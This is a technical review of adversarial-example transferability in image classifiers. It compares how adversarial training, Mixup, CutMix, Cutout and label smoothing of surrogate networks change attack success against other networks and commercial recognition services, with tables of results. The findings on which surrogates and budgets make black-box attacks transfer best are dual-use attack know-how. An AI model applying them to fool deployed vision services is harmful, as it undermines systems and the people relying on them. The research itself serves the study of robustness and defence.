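On CIFAR-10, an attack at 8/255 can move an image about 1.7, which is 170 times the smallest training budget of 0.01. If smoothing explains the gain, it has to extend well beyond the region where the training examples lay. That is plausible because the same weights determine the loss everywhere, but measuring an eigenvalue at clean images cannot confirm it.

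### The measured rise and fall

Zhang and colleagues measured both factors at seven training budgets on each dataset. The largest eigenvalue dropped steeply over the smallest budgets and then levelled off, with very little variation between random seeds. Gradient similarity to standard targets declined more gradually but kept declining. Transfer rose and then fell, as the account predicts from these two trends. The best training budget varied with the dataset and the perturbation budget. In tests on commercial services, a small training budget also helped more than a large one.

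The main comparison uses one adversarially trained setting per dataset. Each setting's accuracy was close to the baseline, at 94.3% against 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% against 96.7% on ImageNette. The table gives untargeted success rates for the standard surrogate, then for the adversarially trained one.

| Dataset and target | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, MobileNetV2 | 7.6% → 15.3% | 18.3% → 59.3% | 49.3% → 97.5% |
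| ImageNette, DenseNet121 | 17.5% → 20.5% | 42.7% → 68.7% | 81.4% → 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 42.3% → 50.3% | 71.4% → 82.7% | 90.6% → 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 70.7% → 65.3% | 93.0% → 92.2% | 98.6% → 98.6% |

On ImageNette, the gain grows with the perturbation budget against three of the four targets. Against MobileNetV2 it is 8 points at 4/255, 41 at 8/255 and 48 at 16/255. Against DenseNet121 it rises from 3 points to 26, then drops to 17 at 16/255, where the standard surrogate's 81.4% success rate leaves room for a gain of at most 19. The overall pattern matches the prediction that smoothness matters more when the attack moves farther from the clean picture. The larger gains on ImageNette also fit, because the same per-pixel budget lets the attack move farther on a larger picture. But part of the difference between the datasets comes from the high baseline on CIFAR-10. Targeted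 attacks on CIFAR-10 start lower and gain more. At 8/255, their success rate against the ResNet50 rose from 39.4% to 60.7%.

DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10 is the only target in the table against which adversarial training brought no gain. A high baseline can hide a gain but can't cause the 5.4-point loss at 4/255. The two-factor account could explain the loss if the surrogate became less similar to this target, because direction matters most when the perturbation is small. With AutoAttack, however, the success rate against DenseNet121 rose from 58.6% to 61.0% at 4/255 and from 80.5% to 86.4% at 8/255. The error bars on these figures range from 3.5 to 7.1 points, so it is unclear whether adversarial training helps or hurts against this target.

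Adversarial training with the smallest budget makes the surrogate smoother and barely changes its gradient similarity to the target. For a ResNet18 surrogate and a standard VGG16 target on CIFAR-10, gradient similarity was 0.141 after standard training and only 0.002 lower after adversarial training with a budget of 0.01. Transfer also improves, so the initial rise in the transfer curve is evidence that smoothness helps. The trade-off between smoothness and similarity appears only as the budget grows.

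The falling part of the curve is harder to interpret. Demontis and colleagues found that more strongly regularized surrogates transfer better on average, but here the smoothest surrogates did not transfer best. Declining gradient similarity could be the reason, but as the training budget grows, gradients also get steadily shorter and the surrogate gets steadily harder to fool. A curve over seven budgets cannot separate these influences.

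### The distribution-shift hypothesis

The Taylor argument gives no reason to expect similarity to fall, so Zhang and colleagues proposed the distribution-shift hypothesis to explain why it does. It starts from the old idea that almost all ways of filling a grid with colours look like static, while the few that look like photographs form a thin surface called the data manifold. Adversarial examples are close to this surface, but many researchers believe they lie off it. If they do, adversarial training shows the surrogate pictures unlike any in the target's training set, and a larger training budget lets those pictures stray further from the surface.

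The formal hypothesis compares a surrogate trained on the same distribution $D$ as the target with one trained on a different distribution $D'$. If $D$ and $D'$ are far enough apart, the second surrogate's average gradient similarity to the target is likely to be lower. The terms "far enough" and "likely" make this hard to refute. For instance, the negligible change at a training budget of 0.01 doesn't contradict the hypothesis, because the shift may be too small.

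There is little direct evidence that off-manifold examples cause the fall in gradient similarity. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how far their training examples lay from the manifold, or compare training on on-manifold and off-manifold examples. They also cite work in which adversarial examples lie on the manifold. In slides for a talk, they said that the fall in similarity "cannot be well-explained theoretically" and called their hypothesis intuitive. Their support comes from data augmentation, which also tends to reduce similarity. This makes it more credible that altering the training data lowers similarity in general, but it does not show that leaving the manifold lowers it in adversarial training.

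A fair test would compare surrogates that are equally smooth but trained on different pictures. One result from Zhang and colleagues comes close. Penalizing the input gradient, which leaves the training pictures unaltered, lowered similarity to the standard VGG16 by 0.002, the same amount as adversarial training at a budget of 0.01. So at that mild strength, there is no sign that the altered pictures themselves reduced similarity.

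### The robust-features explanation

Springer and colleagues had explained the same rise and fall differently, in terms of features, which are patterns in the picture that a network responds to. Some features are robust, such as the overall shape of an animal, which small alterations hardly affect. Others are fragile. For example, a faint texture may help tell cats from dogs in ordinary photographs, but a slight change to the pixels can erase or imitate it. Standard networks use both kinds.

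On this explanation, standard networks share few features, so an attack on one may succeed by altering a few very fragile features that the target doesn't use. A slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every standard network, so attacks on it transfer. A very robust network ignores many fragile features that standard targets use. Attacks on it don't alter those features, so transfer falls again.

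To test this, they altered each of 990 photographs, within a perturbation limit of 16/255, until the surrogate's second-to-last layer responded to it much as it did to one of 10 other photographs. They then showed a target network the altered photograph and the one it imitated, and computed the cosine between the target's two internal responses. If the surrogate and target use similar features, the target should also respond similarly to both.

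For VGG16, this cosine averaged 0.333 with the standard surrogate, 0.528 at a training budget of 0.1, and 0.333 again at a budget of 5. For ViT, it rose from 0.066 to 0.206 at budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, then fell to 0.086. For both convolutional and transformer targets, the cosine peaked near the training budgets that worked best in the targeted attacks.

This is good evidence that attacks on slightly robust surrogates broadly alter a target's internal features as well as its final label. But it doesn't show that feature overlap causes the gain. Copying the response is itself a transfer attack that follows the surrogate's gradient over many steps, so a smoother surrogate could improve the copying without using different features. The cosine also compares how one target represents two pictures, so it measures something quite different from gradient similarity.

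The two explanations make different predictions at small budgets. If slight robustness makes a surrogate's features overlap more with those of standard targets, its gradient should also align better with theirs, even at the clean image. Zhang and colleagues found no such improvement against the standard VGG16 at a budget of 0.01, and alignment gradually declined as budgets grew. This favours smoothness as the explanation of the rise in transfer. The evidence is not decisive, because Springer and colleagues used different networks, and a gradient at one point is a crude summary of a network's features.

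The robust-features explanation of the fall in gradient similarity has the advantage of describing a mechanism. Adversarial training pushes a surrogate to rely less on fragile patterns, so its gradient should point along them less. This reduces its similarity to standard targets, whether or not the training pictures leave the manifold. Training on random noise could help distinguish this explanation from the off-manifold one. Noise takes a picture off the manifold but barely affects any particular fragile pattern, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one. If training on noise reduced similarity as much as adversarial training with changes of the same length, that would support the off-manifold explanation. If similarity stayed high, the loss of fragile features would be the better explanation.

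### Robust networks grow more alike

Jones, Springer, Kenyon and Moore (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, reported that networks with different architectures become more similar as they become more robust. This does not contradict the falling gradient similarity that Zhang and colleagues measured, because Jones and colleagues compared robust networks with one another, while Zhang and colleagues compared increasingly robust surrogates with standard targets.

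Robust training can make networks' gradients much more similar to each other but slightly less similar to those of standard networks. For example, suppose a standard network's gradient has length 1, with a component of 0.10 along a robust direction, 0.36 along a fragile direction that all standard networks share, and the rest along a direction unique to that network. The gradients of two standard networks then have a cosine similarity of $0.10^2+0.36^2\approx0.14$. If every robust network's gradient points entirely along the robust direction, two robust networks have a cosine similarity of 1, but a robust and a standard network have a similarity of only 0.10.

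*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) tested ResNets and VGGs on CIFAR-10 to see whether image changes that have little effect on one network's inner layers also have little effect on another's. After adversarial training, even networks with different architectures agreed substantially. Agreement between two ResNets dropped when one had standard training and the other adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in gradients. The mildly trained surrogate that was no closer to a standard VGG16 in gradient similarity was 0.047 closer to an adversarially trained one.

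### Two recent studies with opposite results

Two recent studies reached opposite conclusions about whether robust networks make better surrogates for attacking standard targets. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with standard versions. In the main transfer test, they used both versions of four small architectures as surrogates to attack larger networks on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The attack sums gradients at 20 brightness levels between a black image and the picture, with momentum from step to step. The adversarially trained surrogates produced more effective attacks than the standard ones against standard targets, and their advantage was much larger against adversarially trained targets.

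Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks across 181 networks. They took their robust networks from RobustBench, a public collection of defended models, and used the weakest, median and strongest of them as surrogates on each dataset. These robust surrogates did far worse than standard surrogates against standard targets.

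| Study | Dataset and perturbation budget | Errors of standard targets, standard surrogates | Errors of standard targets, robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | ImageNet, 16/255 | 67.1% | 73.4% |
| Fenaux and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | 57.4% | 29.6–32.4% |
| Fenaux and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 77.4% | 20.7–28.2% |

These error rates include pictures that the targets mislabel without any attack. In the second study, the error rate without an attack is 24.2% on ImageNet and 6.0% on CIFAR-10, so attacks from the robust surrogates raised the ImageNet error by at most about 8 points.

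Much of the poor result is probably due to how strongly the surrogates were trained. RobustBench tests its CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 per pixel value, which allows a longer change than any training budget in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. On ImageNet it uses 4/255, which allows a change of length about 6 for a 224 by 224 pixel image. Springer and colleagues found the peak for convolutional targets at a training budget of only 0.1. Models built for RobustBench's tests therefore belong at the strong-training end of the curve, where both explanations predict poor transfer to standard targets.

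Results from one of the nine attacks further support this reading. The attack first continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate, without adversarial examples, and collects several versions of the network to attack together. With the median robust surrogate on CIFAR-10, it raised the error rate of standard targets to 91.9%, while none of the other eight attacks got above 30%. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the extra training removes some of the surrogate's robustness. Using several networks could also help, but the size of the jump makes it likely that heavy robustness had been blocking transfer.

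The perturbation budget matters too. Fenaux and colleagues attacked at the same budgets that RobustBench uses to test its defended models, so their attacks must often have failed on the surrogate itself. The two-factor account does not cover such attacks. At 16/255, the budget Awad and colleagues used, an attack has far more room to fool a robust surrogate, and smoothness can help over a longer distance. On ImageNette, Zhang and colleagues found a gain against MobileNetV2 six times as large at 16/255 as at 4/255.

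The choice of standard surrogates may have widened the gap further. Where they could, Fenaux and colleagues used the standard networks named in each attack's original paper, and those may suit the attacks especially well. Awad and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using the same four small architectures for both kinds of training. But they had only one adversarially trained version of each, so we can't tell from their results where transfer peaks.

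Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether a more robust surrogate transfers better. They took ten defended CIFAR-10 models, ranging from the least to the most robust, and used each to attack the other defended models. They measured robustness as accuracy under AutoAttack with full access to the model. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that robustness was not a significant factor. Ten surrogates are too few to establish that, because a correlation would have to reach about 0.63 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. A linear correlation can also miss a rise followed by a fall. All the surrogates and targets were defended models, so the result is little evidence about whether slight robustness helps against standard targets.

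## Mixup, CutMix and Cutout: better accuracy, worse transfer

The main support for the distribution-shift hypothesis comes from data augmentation, which alters training pictures to make them more varied. Zhang and colleagues tested three popular kinds, Mixup, CutMix and Cutout. All three made surrogates more accurate on ordinary test pictures, but almost every setting also made the surrogates' adversarial examples transfer worse.

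### How the three augmentations work

Mixup blends two training pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion. For pictures $x_i$ and $x_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$,

$$\tilde x = b\,x_i+(1-b)\,x_j,\qquad \tilde y = b\,y_i+(1-b)\,y_j,$$

where $b$ is a random number between 0 and 1, every value being equally likely. If $x_i$ shows a cat, $x_j$ shows a truck and $b$ is 0.7, the network sees a cat with a faint truck over it and learns to answer "70% cat, 30% truck".

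CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another:

$$\tilde x = M\odot x_i+(1-M)\odot x_j.$$

Here $M$ is a grid of ones and zeros that marks which picture each pixel comes from, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The label is again a blend, weighted by the area each picture occupies.

Cutout blanks out a region and keeps the original label, so $\tilde x = M\odot x_i$ and $\tilde y = y_i$.

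Zhang and colleagues set the strength of CutMix by its probability, as they did for Mixup. For Cutout, they varied the maximum side length of the blank square, from 8 to 24 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 80 to 160 on ImageNette. At the strongest setting, the square can cover just over half of a picture on either dataset, but its size and position vary, and it is often smaller.

Under the distribution-shift hypothesis, gradient similarity to standard targets should fall if the altered data are far enough from the original data. All three augmentations produce pictures unlike the originals, and Mixup and CutMix also attach labels that no standard network trains on. The hypothesis includes no way to compare a half-blank picture with a blended label, so it does not imply that Mixup and CutMix will cause the largest falls, though that is natural to expect. Zhang and colleagues saw the measurements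 before they concluded that changing labels does more damage than changing pixels.

### The measurements

On CIFAR-10, gradient similarity to the standard VGG16 fell from 0.141 with standard training to 0.103 with Cutout, 0.036 with CutMix and 0.035 with Mixup. Mixup increased the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients from 82 to 88 degrees, which is almost perpendicular. Similarity generally fell as augmentation got stronger.

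Mixup and CutMix also lowered similarity considerably on ImageNette, but Cutout left it close to the baseline. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning explains the difference. Their ImageNette surrogates were pretrained on complete ImageNet images, and hiding some pixels during fine-tuning may not undo what they had learned.

Smoothness did not follow the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, all three augmentations mostly made the surrogate rougher, but roughness did not rise steadily with augmentation strength. On ImageNette, smoothness rose and fell as strength increased, and it differed widely between random seeds.

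The table compares test accuracy with the success rate of untargeted PGD attacks at 8/255.

| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: success on ResNet50 | ImageNette: accuracy | ImageNette: success on DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 79.9% | 96.7% | 42.7% |
| Mixup, weakest | 95.0% | 57.1% | 97.1% | 22.7% |
| Mixup, strongest | 96.1% | 31.3% | 97.6% | 12.0% |
| CutMix, weakest | 95.5% | 46.4% | 97.1% | 18.1% |
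| CutMix, strongest | 95.9% | 19.5% | 97.7% | 9.3% |
| Cutout, weakest | 95.1% | 78.7% | 96.9% | 40.5% |
| Cutout, strongest | 95.8% | 63.9% | 97.0% | 34.5% |

Using Mixup with a probability of only 0.1 lowers the attack success rate against the ResNet50 by 23 points, and CutMix lowers it by 34. A larger perturbation budget does not make up for the loss. The strongest CutMix surrogate fooled the ResNet50 29.4% of the time at 16/255, while the standard surrogate fooled it 54.3% of the time at 4/255. The standard surrogate did better in this comparison against all four CIFAR-10 targets.

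Weak Cutout barely hurts transfer. In a few cases it beat standard training, but in the untargeted tests the gain was at most 1.6 points, which is within the error bars.

The ranking also held on Baidu's commercial image-recognition service. At 16/255, untargeted examples from the standard ImageNette surrogate succeeded 53.8% of the time, compared with 48.4% with Cutout, 39.6% with Mixup and 35.0% with CutMix. Zhang and colleagues point out that this result conflicts with a large study of commercial services by Mao and colleagues (2022), who found no strong link between data augmentation and transfer.

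### Some of the damage depends on the attack

The AutoAttack results preserve the ranking but change the size of the effect. These are the CIFAR-10 success rates against the ResNet50 at 16/255:

| Surrogate training | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.8% | 83.2% |
| Mixup, strongest | 49.9% | 64.1% |
| CutMix, strongest | 29.4% | 44.4% |

Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers the standard surrogate's success rate but raises the success rates of the other two by about 15 points, so the gap between standard training and Mixup shrinks from 43 points to 19. The other three CIFAR-10 targets show the same pattern, but ImageNette does not.

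Strong Mixup and CutMix probably leave a CIFAR-10 surrogate with gradients that partly mislead PGD. Some of the loss in transfer would then come from a poor attack on the surrogate. The two-factor account leaves this out because it assumes that the attack works. The rest of the loss is still large.

This may also bear on a result in *CutMix* (2019), the paper that introduced the method. Networks trained with CutMix withstood adversarial attacks better than those trained with Mixup or Cutout. A little robustness from adversarial training goes with better transfer. CutMix also adds some robustness but produces the worst surrogates of the three, so robustness in itself can't be what makes a surrogate good.

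### How well the account fits

On CIFAR-10, gradient similarity fell and smoothness mostly worsened. The two-factor account predicts a clear drop in transfer under those conditions, which is what happened. A different result would have counted against the account. Zhang and colleagues describe augmentation as a complex trade-off between the two factors, but that description doesn't fit cases where both get worse.

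Gradient similarity provides most of the predictive power. On both datasets, transfer was lower at the strongest setting of Mixup and CutMix than at the weakest, while smoothness changed irregularly. Smoothness alone could not have predicted the ranking, especially on ImageNette.

Similarity does not explain everything either. The Mixup and CutMix surrogates had almost identical similarity to the standard VGG16, at 0.035 and 0.036, yet CutMix did much worse against it. At 8/255, the weakest setting gave success rates of 49.1% for Mixup and 37.6% for CutMix, and the strongest gave 27.6% and 15.7%. Smoothness could explain this gap if the CutMix surrogate were rougher, but that is difficult to check because the smoothness readings are irregular. Misleading gradients could also contribute.

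These tests support the distribution-shift hypothesis fairly well. Similarity fell where the hypothesis predicted it could, and Mixup surrogates align much better with Mixup-trained targets than with standard ones. But CutMix can help in some cases. *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge* (2022) trained surrogates on all the probabilities that a trained teacher network assigns to each picture. "Dark knowledge" is the information in the probabilities for the wrong labels. Without any mixing, these surrogates were about as good as ordinary ones or slightly better. With CutMix, attack success rose by up to 27.0%.

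The pasted pictures are as unusual there as in ordinary CutMix, but the labels come from a teacher network that has processed the pasted picture, whereas ordinary CutMix calculates them from areas. If a rectangle of plain sky covers a third of a cat photograph, the area rule takes a third of the label away from "cat", but the teacher may still give "cat" nearly all the probability. This supports the view that artificial labels cause most of the harm, and it counts against any version of the hypothesis in which unusual pictures are enough to cause it. The comparison is loose, however, because those tests used a single-step attack, which depends less on smoothness than PGD does.

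### Why Mixup does not make the loss smoother

Theory gives a reason to expect Mixup to improve smoothness. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, showed that Mixup approximately adds penalties on a network's gradients and curvature to the ordinary training loss. (They are a different group from the one behind the two-factor account.)

The argument starts by treating a mixed picture as an original that has moved part of the way towards another picture. Write it as $x_i+s\,v$, where $v=x_j-x_i$ and $s=1-b$. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so training on a blended label has the same average effect as picking one of the two original labels at random, with probabilities $b$ and $1-b$. Call the picture whose label gets picked $x_i$. The picture with the larger share is more likely to supply the label, so $s$ averages 1/3 and $s^2$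 averages 1/6. A second-order Taylor expansion then gives, for each training picture,

$$\ell_{\text{mix}}\approx \ell+\tfrac13\,\nabla_x\ell\cdot\mathbb E[v]+\tfrac1{12}\,\mathbb E\big[v^{\top}\nabla_x^2\ell\;v\big].$$

The last term is the curvature of the loss, averaged over the directions toward other training images. Lowering it should make the loss smoother along those directions.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues split this term into two parts, one from the slope of the network's raw score and one from the score's curvature. In the many networks that use ReLU units, the raw score is piecewise linear in the input image, so its curvature is zero almost everywhere and only the slope part remains. For two-class problems, they proved that the approximate Mixup loss is an upper bound on an approximate adversarial loss with a small budget. They argue that Mixup therefore protects against small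 attacks, which tend to take a single step, and they leave stronger multi-step attacks such as PGD to future work. They checked the Taylor approximation on a toy dataset of two-dimensional points.

*On Mixup Regularization* (2020), which independently derived similar penalties, found that they were smaller in networks trained with Mixup than in networks trained without it. This is evidence that the penalty works, so the increase in curvature measured on CIFAR-10 needs explaining.

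Part of the answer is that the penalty averages curvature over directions between training pictures, while the smoothness measure uses only the sharpest direction. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 20 in a direction whose cosine with $v$ is 0.05. This curvature adds only $20\times0.05^2=0.05$ to the curvature along $v$, so Mixup would hardly penalize it, but the largest eigenvalue would be at least 20.

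The approximation is also good only for small perturbations, as *On Mixup Regularization* acknowledges, and Mixup makes large ones. Two CIFAR-10 pictures are typically about 19 apart in L2 distance, so mixing one a third of the way toward the other moves it about 6, whereas an attack at 8/255 moves it at most about 1.7. Mixup can therefore make the loss more regular across the wide gaps between pictures without making it smooth close to each one.

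Mixup may even create a bend in the loss at the clean picture. If a network fit Mixup perfectly, blending in a share $s$ of another picture would lower the probability of the correct label from 1 to $1-s$. The loss would then rise as $-\ln(1-s)$, which is about $s$ when $s$ is small. In the opposite direction the loss can't fall below zero, so its slope must change abruptly at the clean picture, which is where Zhang and colleagues measure curvature. A real network would round off this corner, but some of the curvature could remain. Standard training creates no such corner, since the loss can stay near zero for some distance around each picture. This explanation is a conjecture. Measuring curvature at several distances from clean pictures would test it, because the excess should fade as the distance grows.

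Lower confidence is unlikely to explain why Mixup, CutMix and Cutout all tended to roughen the loss. A less confident network can have a more curved loss, because cross-entropy flattens out at high confidence. But label smoothing also lowers confidence, and it makes surrogates smoother. *CutMix* also reports that Mixup and Cutout made over-confidence worse, while CutMix reduced it.

### Does better generalization mean better transfer?

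Generalization is how well a network performs on data it did not train on. Wang and Farnia (2022), in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, argued that surrogates that generalize better produce adversarial examples that transfer better. The idea is appealing because an adversarial example should work on unseen networks, much as a network should work on unseen pictures. According to Zhang and colleagues, Wang and Farnia supported it by showing that spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer of a network can stretch its input, improved both generalization and transfer.

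Strong Mixup is a counterexample. It raised CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 94.4% to 96.1%, removing almost a third of the errors, but attack success against the ResNet50 fell from 79.9% to 31.3%. The gap between training and test accuracy, another common measure of generalization, also shrank from 5.6 to 3.9 points. The accuracy figures come from one random seed, but on each dataset all six augmented settings were more accurate than standard training, and none clearly transferred better.

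The gaps on ImageNette are even more striking but less informative. The strongest CutMix surrogate scored 82.5% on training data and 97.7% on test data, a gap of −15.3 points. The training figure probably includes altered pictures, which are harder to classify, so it is not comparable with the figure for standard training.

These results refute the general rule but don't cast doubt on what Wang and Farnia observed. Zhang and colleagues note that spectral normalization also limits the length of the input gradient, and they attribute the improved transfer to greater smoothness. If they are right, spectral normalization improved generalization and transfer separately. Adversarial training with a small budget also fits this explanation, since it improved transfer in most tests while slightly lowering accuracy.

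Transfer depends on the direction in which a network's loss increases around natural images. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the labels the network predicts for those images. Two networks can predict the same label for every natural image and still have perpendicular gradients. For an attacker who downloads a pretrained model, the most accurate one may therefore be a poor choice, particularly among vision transformers, which are usually trained with heavy augmentation.

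### Augmentation during the attack

Attackers can also use augmentation without retraining anything. At each step, the attack makes several altered copies of the current picture, computes the surrogate's gradient at each copy and follows the average:

$$\bar g_t=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_x\,\ell_F\big(D_k(x_t),\,y\big),$$

where $D_k$ is the $k$-th alteration. The surrogate $F$ stays the same throughout.

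In *The Ultimate Combo*, Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2023) tested 46 augmentations this way. One of their baselines, DST, already used random resizing, shifting and scaling of pixel values. On ImageNet at 16/255, it fooled normally trained targets 82.1% of the time. They searched over all the augmentations and found a combination of 33 that reached 92.6%.

The same augmentation can have opposite effects in training and in the attack. With an Inception-v3 surrogate, adding Cutout to DST raised average success from 81.8% to 84.1%, whereas strong Cutout in training lowers it. Adding CutMix to DST cut success to 54.0%, so CutMix was harmful in the attack as well as in training. This version of CutMix can replace up to half the picture with part of another one while the attack keeps using the original label, so many of the gradients may reflect the wrong object. The attack in *Admix* (2021)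 mixes pictures more gently, adding a second picture at a fifth of its normal strength and keeping the original label.

To explain the gains, Yun and colleagues proved that averaging over random noise smooths the gradient that the attack follows. If the surrogate's gradient is never longer than $I$, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged gradient changes by at most

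$$\frac{I}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

per unit of distance. (Their paper has $\sigma^2$ in place of $\sigma$, because of a slip in the last integral.) More noise therefore gives a steadier gradient. They also measured the cosine between gradients at consecutive steps, and attacks with steadier gradients tended to transfer better. The match was imperfect. Adding Gaussian noise gave the steadiest gradients of all but transferred slightly worse than one of their combinations, and they concluded that other factors may matter as well.

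In *Rethinking Mixup for Improving the Adversarial Transferability*, Wang and Yin (2023) propose a different explanation for attacks that mix images: adversarial examples transfer better when they lie where the decision boundaries of several classes meet, and Admix tends to push them there. Both this and the smoothing explanation could be true.

The earlier two-dimensional example, in which only $u$ affects the target, helps show why averaging gradients differs from retraining. Suppose the surrogate's loss rises by $u+0.1\sin(50v)$, a steady slope with fine ripples across it. Its gradient at the clean point is $(1,5)$, which has a cosine of only 0.20 with the target's gradient. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cancels the ripples almost completely, reducing the second entry to about 0.00002 and raising the cosine to almost exactly 1. Smoothness and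 gradient similarity both improve, much as Wu and colleagues found when they averaged gradients on real networks, because the surrogate had already learned the right slope and the ripples were hiding it.

Averaging gradients can't correct a surrogate that has learned the wrong slope. The flat surrogate in that example, whose loss rises by $0.28u+0.96v$, has the same gradient everywhere, so averaging leaves it unchanged and the attack still fails. Averaging doesn't remove broad curvature either. With a loss of $u+0.1v+10v^2$, the averaged gradient equals the original one at every point. Training with Mixup or CutMix changes the slope itself, because the network adjusts its weights to fit blended labels that a standard target model never had to fit.

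## Label smoothing: a smoother model that transfers worse

Mixup and CutMix change the training pictures and their labels together, so it is hard to tell which change does the harm. Label smoothing changes only the labels. It takes some probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over the wrong ones. With ten classes, the ordinary label for a cat picture gives "cat" 100% and every other class 0%. Smoothing with a strength of 0.1 gives "cat" 90% and each of the other nine classes about 1.1%. At a strength of 0.5, "cat" gets 50% and each other class about 5.6%. For $m$ classes and a strength of $p$, the label is

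$$q_y=1-p,\qquad q_k=\frac{p}{m-1}\ \text{ for } k\neq y.$$

The trick is popular because it discourages over-confidence and often makes a classifier slightly more accurate.

### Smoothness, similarity and transfer

Zhang and colleagues tested label smoothing at five strengths from 0.1 to 0.5. Surrogates became steadily smoother as the strength increased, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. None of the other three augmentations did this. But gradient similarity to the standard VGG16 fell by two-thirds, from 0.141 to 0.047.

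Label smoothing also reduced transfer. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD examples from the standard surrogate fooled the ResNet50 79.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% at the weakest smoothing and 50.7% at the strongest. On ImageNette, success against the DenseNet121 fell from 42.7% to 14.7% at the weakest smoothing and 10.2% at the strongest. The most strongly smoothed ImageNette surrogate nevertheless had the highest test accuracy of all the surrogates in the main comparison, at 98.0%. Success also fell against commercial services, for example from 52.2% to 33.6% on Alibaba Cloud at 16/255.

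Because the two factors moved in opposite directions, the two-factor account did not predict whether transfer would improve or worsen. The result does show that a smoother surrogate can transfer much worse. It also allows a test of the prediction that smoothness matters more at larger perturbation budgets. If that is right, label-smoothed surrogates should catch up with the standard one as the budget grows, but on ImageNette they did not. The surrogate with the weakest smoothing reached 34% to 52% of the standard surrogate's success rate at 8/255, depending on the target, and 41% to 50% at 16/255.

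### What label smoothing does to the attacker's gradient

An alternative explanation is that label smoothing shrinks or distorts the surrogate's gradient so much that PGD works poorly on the surrogate itself. This is called gradient masking, where a network looks robust because the attack cannot find a good direction. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) examines label smoothing as a possible cause of masking in adversarially trained networks.

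Let $z_k$ be the network's raw score for class $k$, and $s_k$ the probability it gives that class. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $z_k$ is $s_k-q_k$, so the input gradient is

$$\nabla_x\ell=\sum_k (s_k-q_k)\,\nabla_x z_k.$$

A network that fits a smoothed label perfectly has $s_k=q_k$ for every class, so the gradient of its training loss is zero. An attacker who used that loss would have no direction to follow. But the attacks here use the ordinary hard label, with $q_y=1$, which gives

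$$\nabla_x\ell=\sum_{k\neq y}s_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\big).$$

Each term is the direction that raises one wrong class's score relative to the correct one, weighted by the wrong class's probability. Label smoothing makes these weights larger at confident predictions. They add up to 0.1 if the network fits a label smoothed with strength 0.1, but to 0.0001 for a standard network that gives the correct class a probability of 99.99%.

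The gradients of the scores, however, get smaller. A network outputs 90% for the correct class and 1.1% for each of the others when the correct score exceeds the others by only $\ln 81\approx4.4$. At a smoothing strength of 0.5, the gap is 2.2. A standard network has no such limit, because a wider gap always lowers its training loss.

Smaller scores do not by themselves protect a network. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, approximated the per-pixel change needed to turn class $y$ into class $k$ as

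$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{z_y-z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_k\|_1}.$$

On handwritten digits, label smoothing shrank both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction, and the network became very slightly easier to fool. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argues that the smaller denominator makes networks more robust, but its formula has a 1 in place of the score gap, so it omits the shrinking numerator. PGD also ignores the gradient's length (discussed in the section on the theorem), so if label smoothing disrupts PGD, it must do so by changing the gradient's direction.

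Label smoothing changes the direction of the loss gradient partly by changing the weight on each class's score gradient. Suppose a standard ten-class network gives a cat picture 99.9% for "cat", 0.09% for "dog" and 0.01% for everything else. "Dog" then has 90% of the weight on the wrong classes in the attacker's gradient. In a network that fits a smoothed label, each wrong class has 11%. If both networks have the same ten score gradients, perpendicular to one another and equally long, the cosine between their loss gradients is 0.78. It would be 1 if the weights were also the same. The measured similarity fell much further, to a third of its baseline, so label smoothing probably changes the score gradients as well.

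### Why the smoothness may be misleading

The same formulas raise doubts about the measured smoothness. The surrogates are ResNets with ReLU units, so their scores are piecewise linear in the picture, and all the curvature at a clean picture comes from the step that turns scores into probabilities. With two classes and a score gap $M=z_y-z_k$, the largest eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_{\max}=s_y(1-s_y)\,\|\nabla_x M\|^2.$$

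Label smoothing can lower this eigenvalue by flattening the scores. With two classes, however, the curvature lies entirely along the gradient. Moving in that direction changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so the attack's path is already straight and a smaller eigenvalue does not improve it. With ten classes, the path can bend because the weights on the wrong classes shift as the picture changes. It can also bend where the attack crosses from one linear piece to another, which the Hessian at the clean picture does not capture. Some of the smoothness that label smoothing appears to add may therefore be useless to an attacker.

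Attacks on label-smoothed networks suggest that their loss is far from smooth at larger distances. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with labels that gave the correct class 19% and each wrong class 9%. This was much stronger smoothing than Zhang and colleagues used. The network labelled 94.7% of clean pictures correctly. They then attacked it directly at 8/255 and did the same to an adversarially trained network for comparison.

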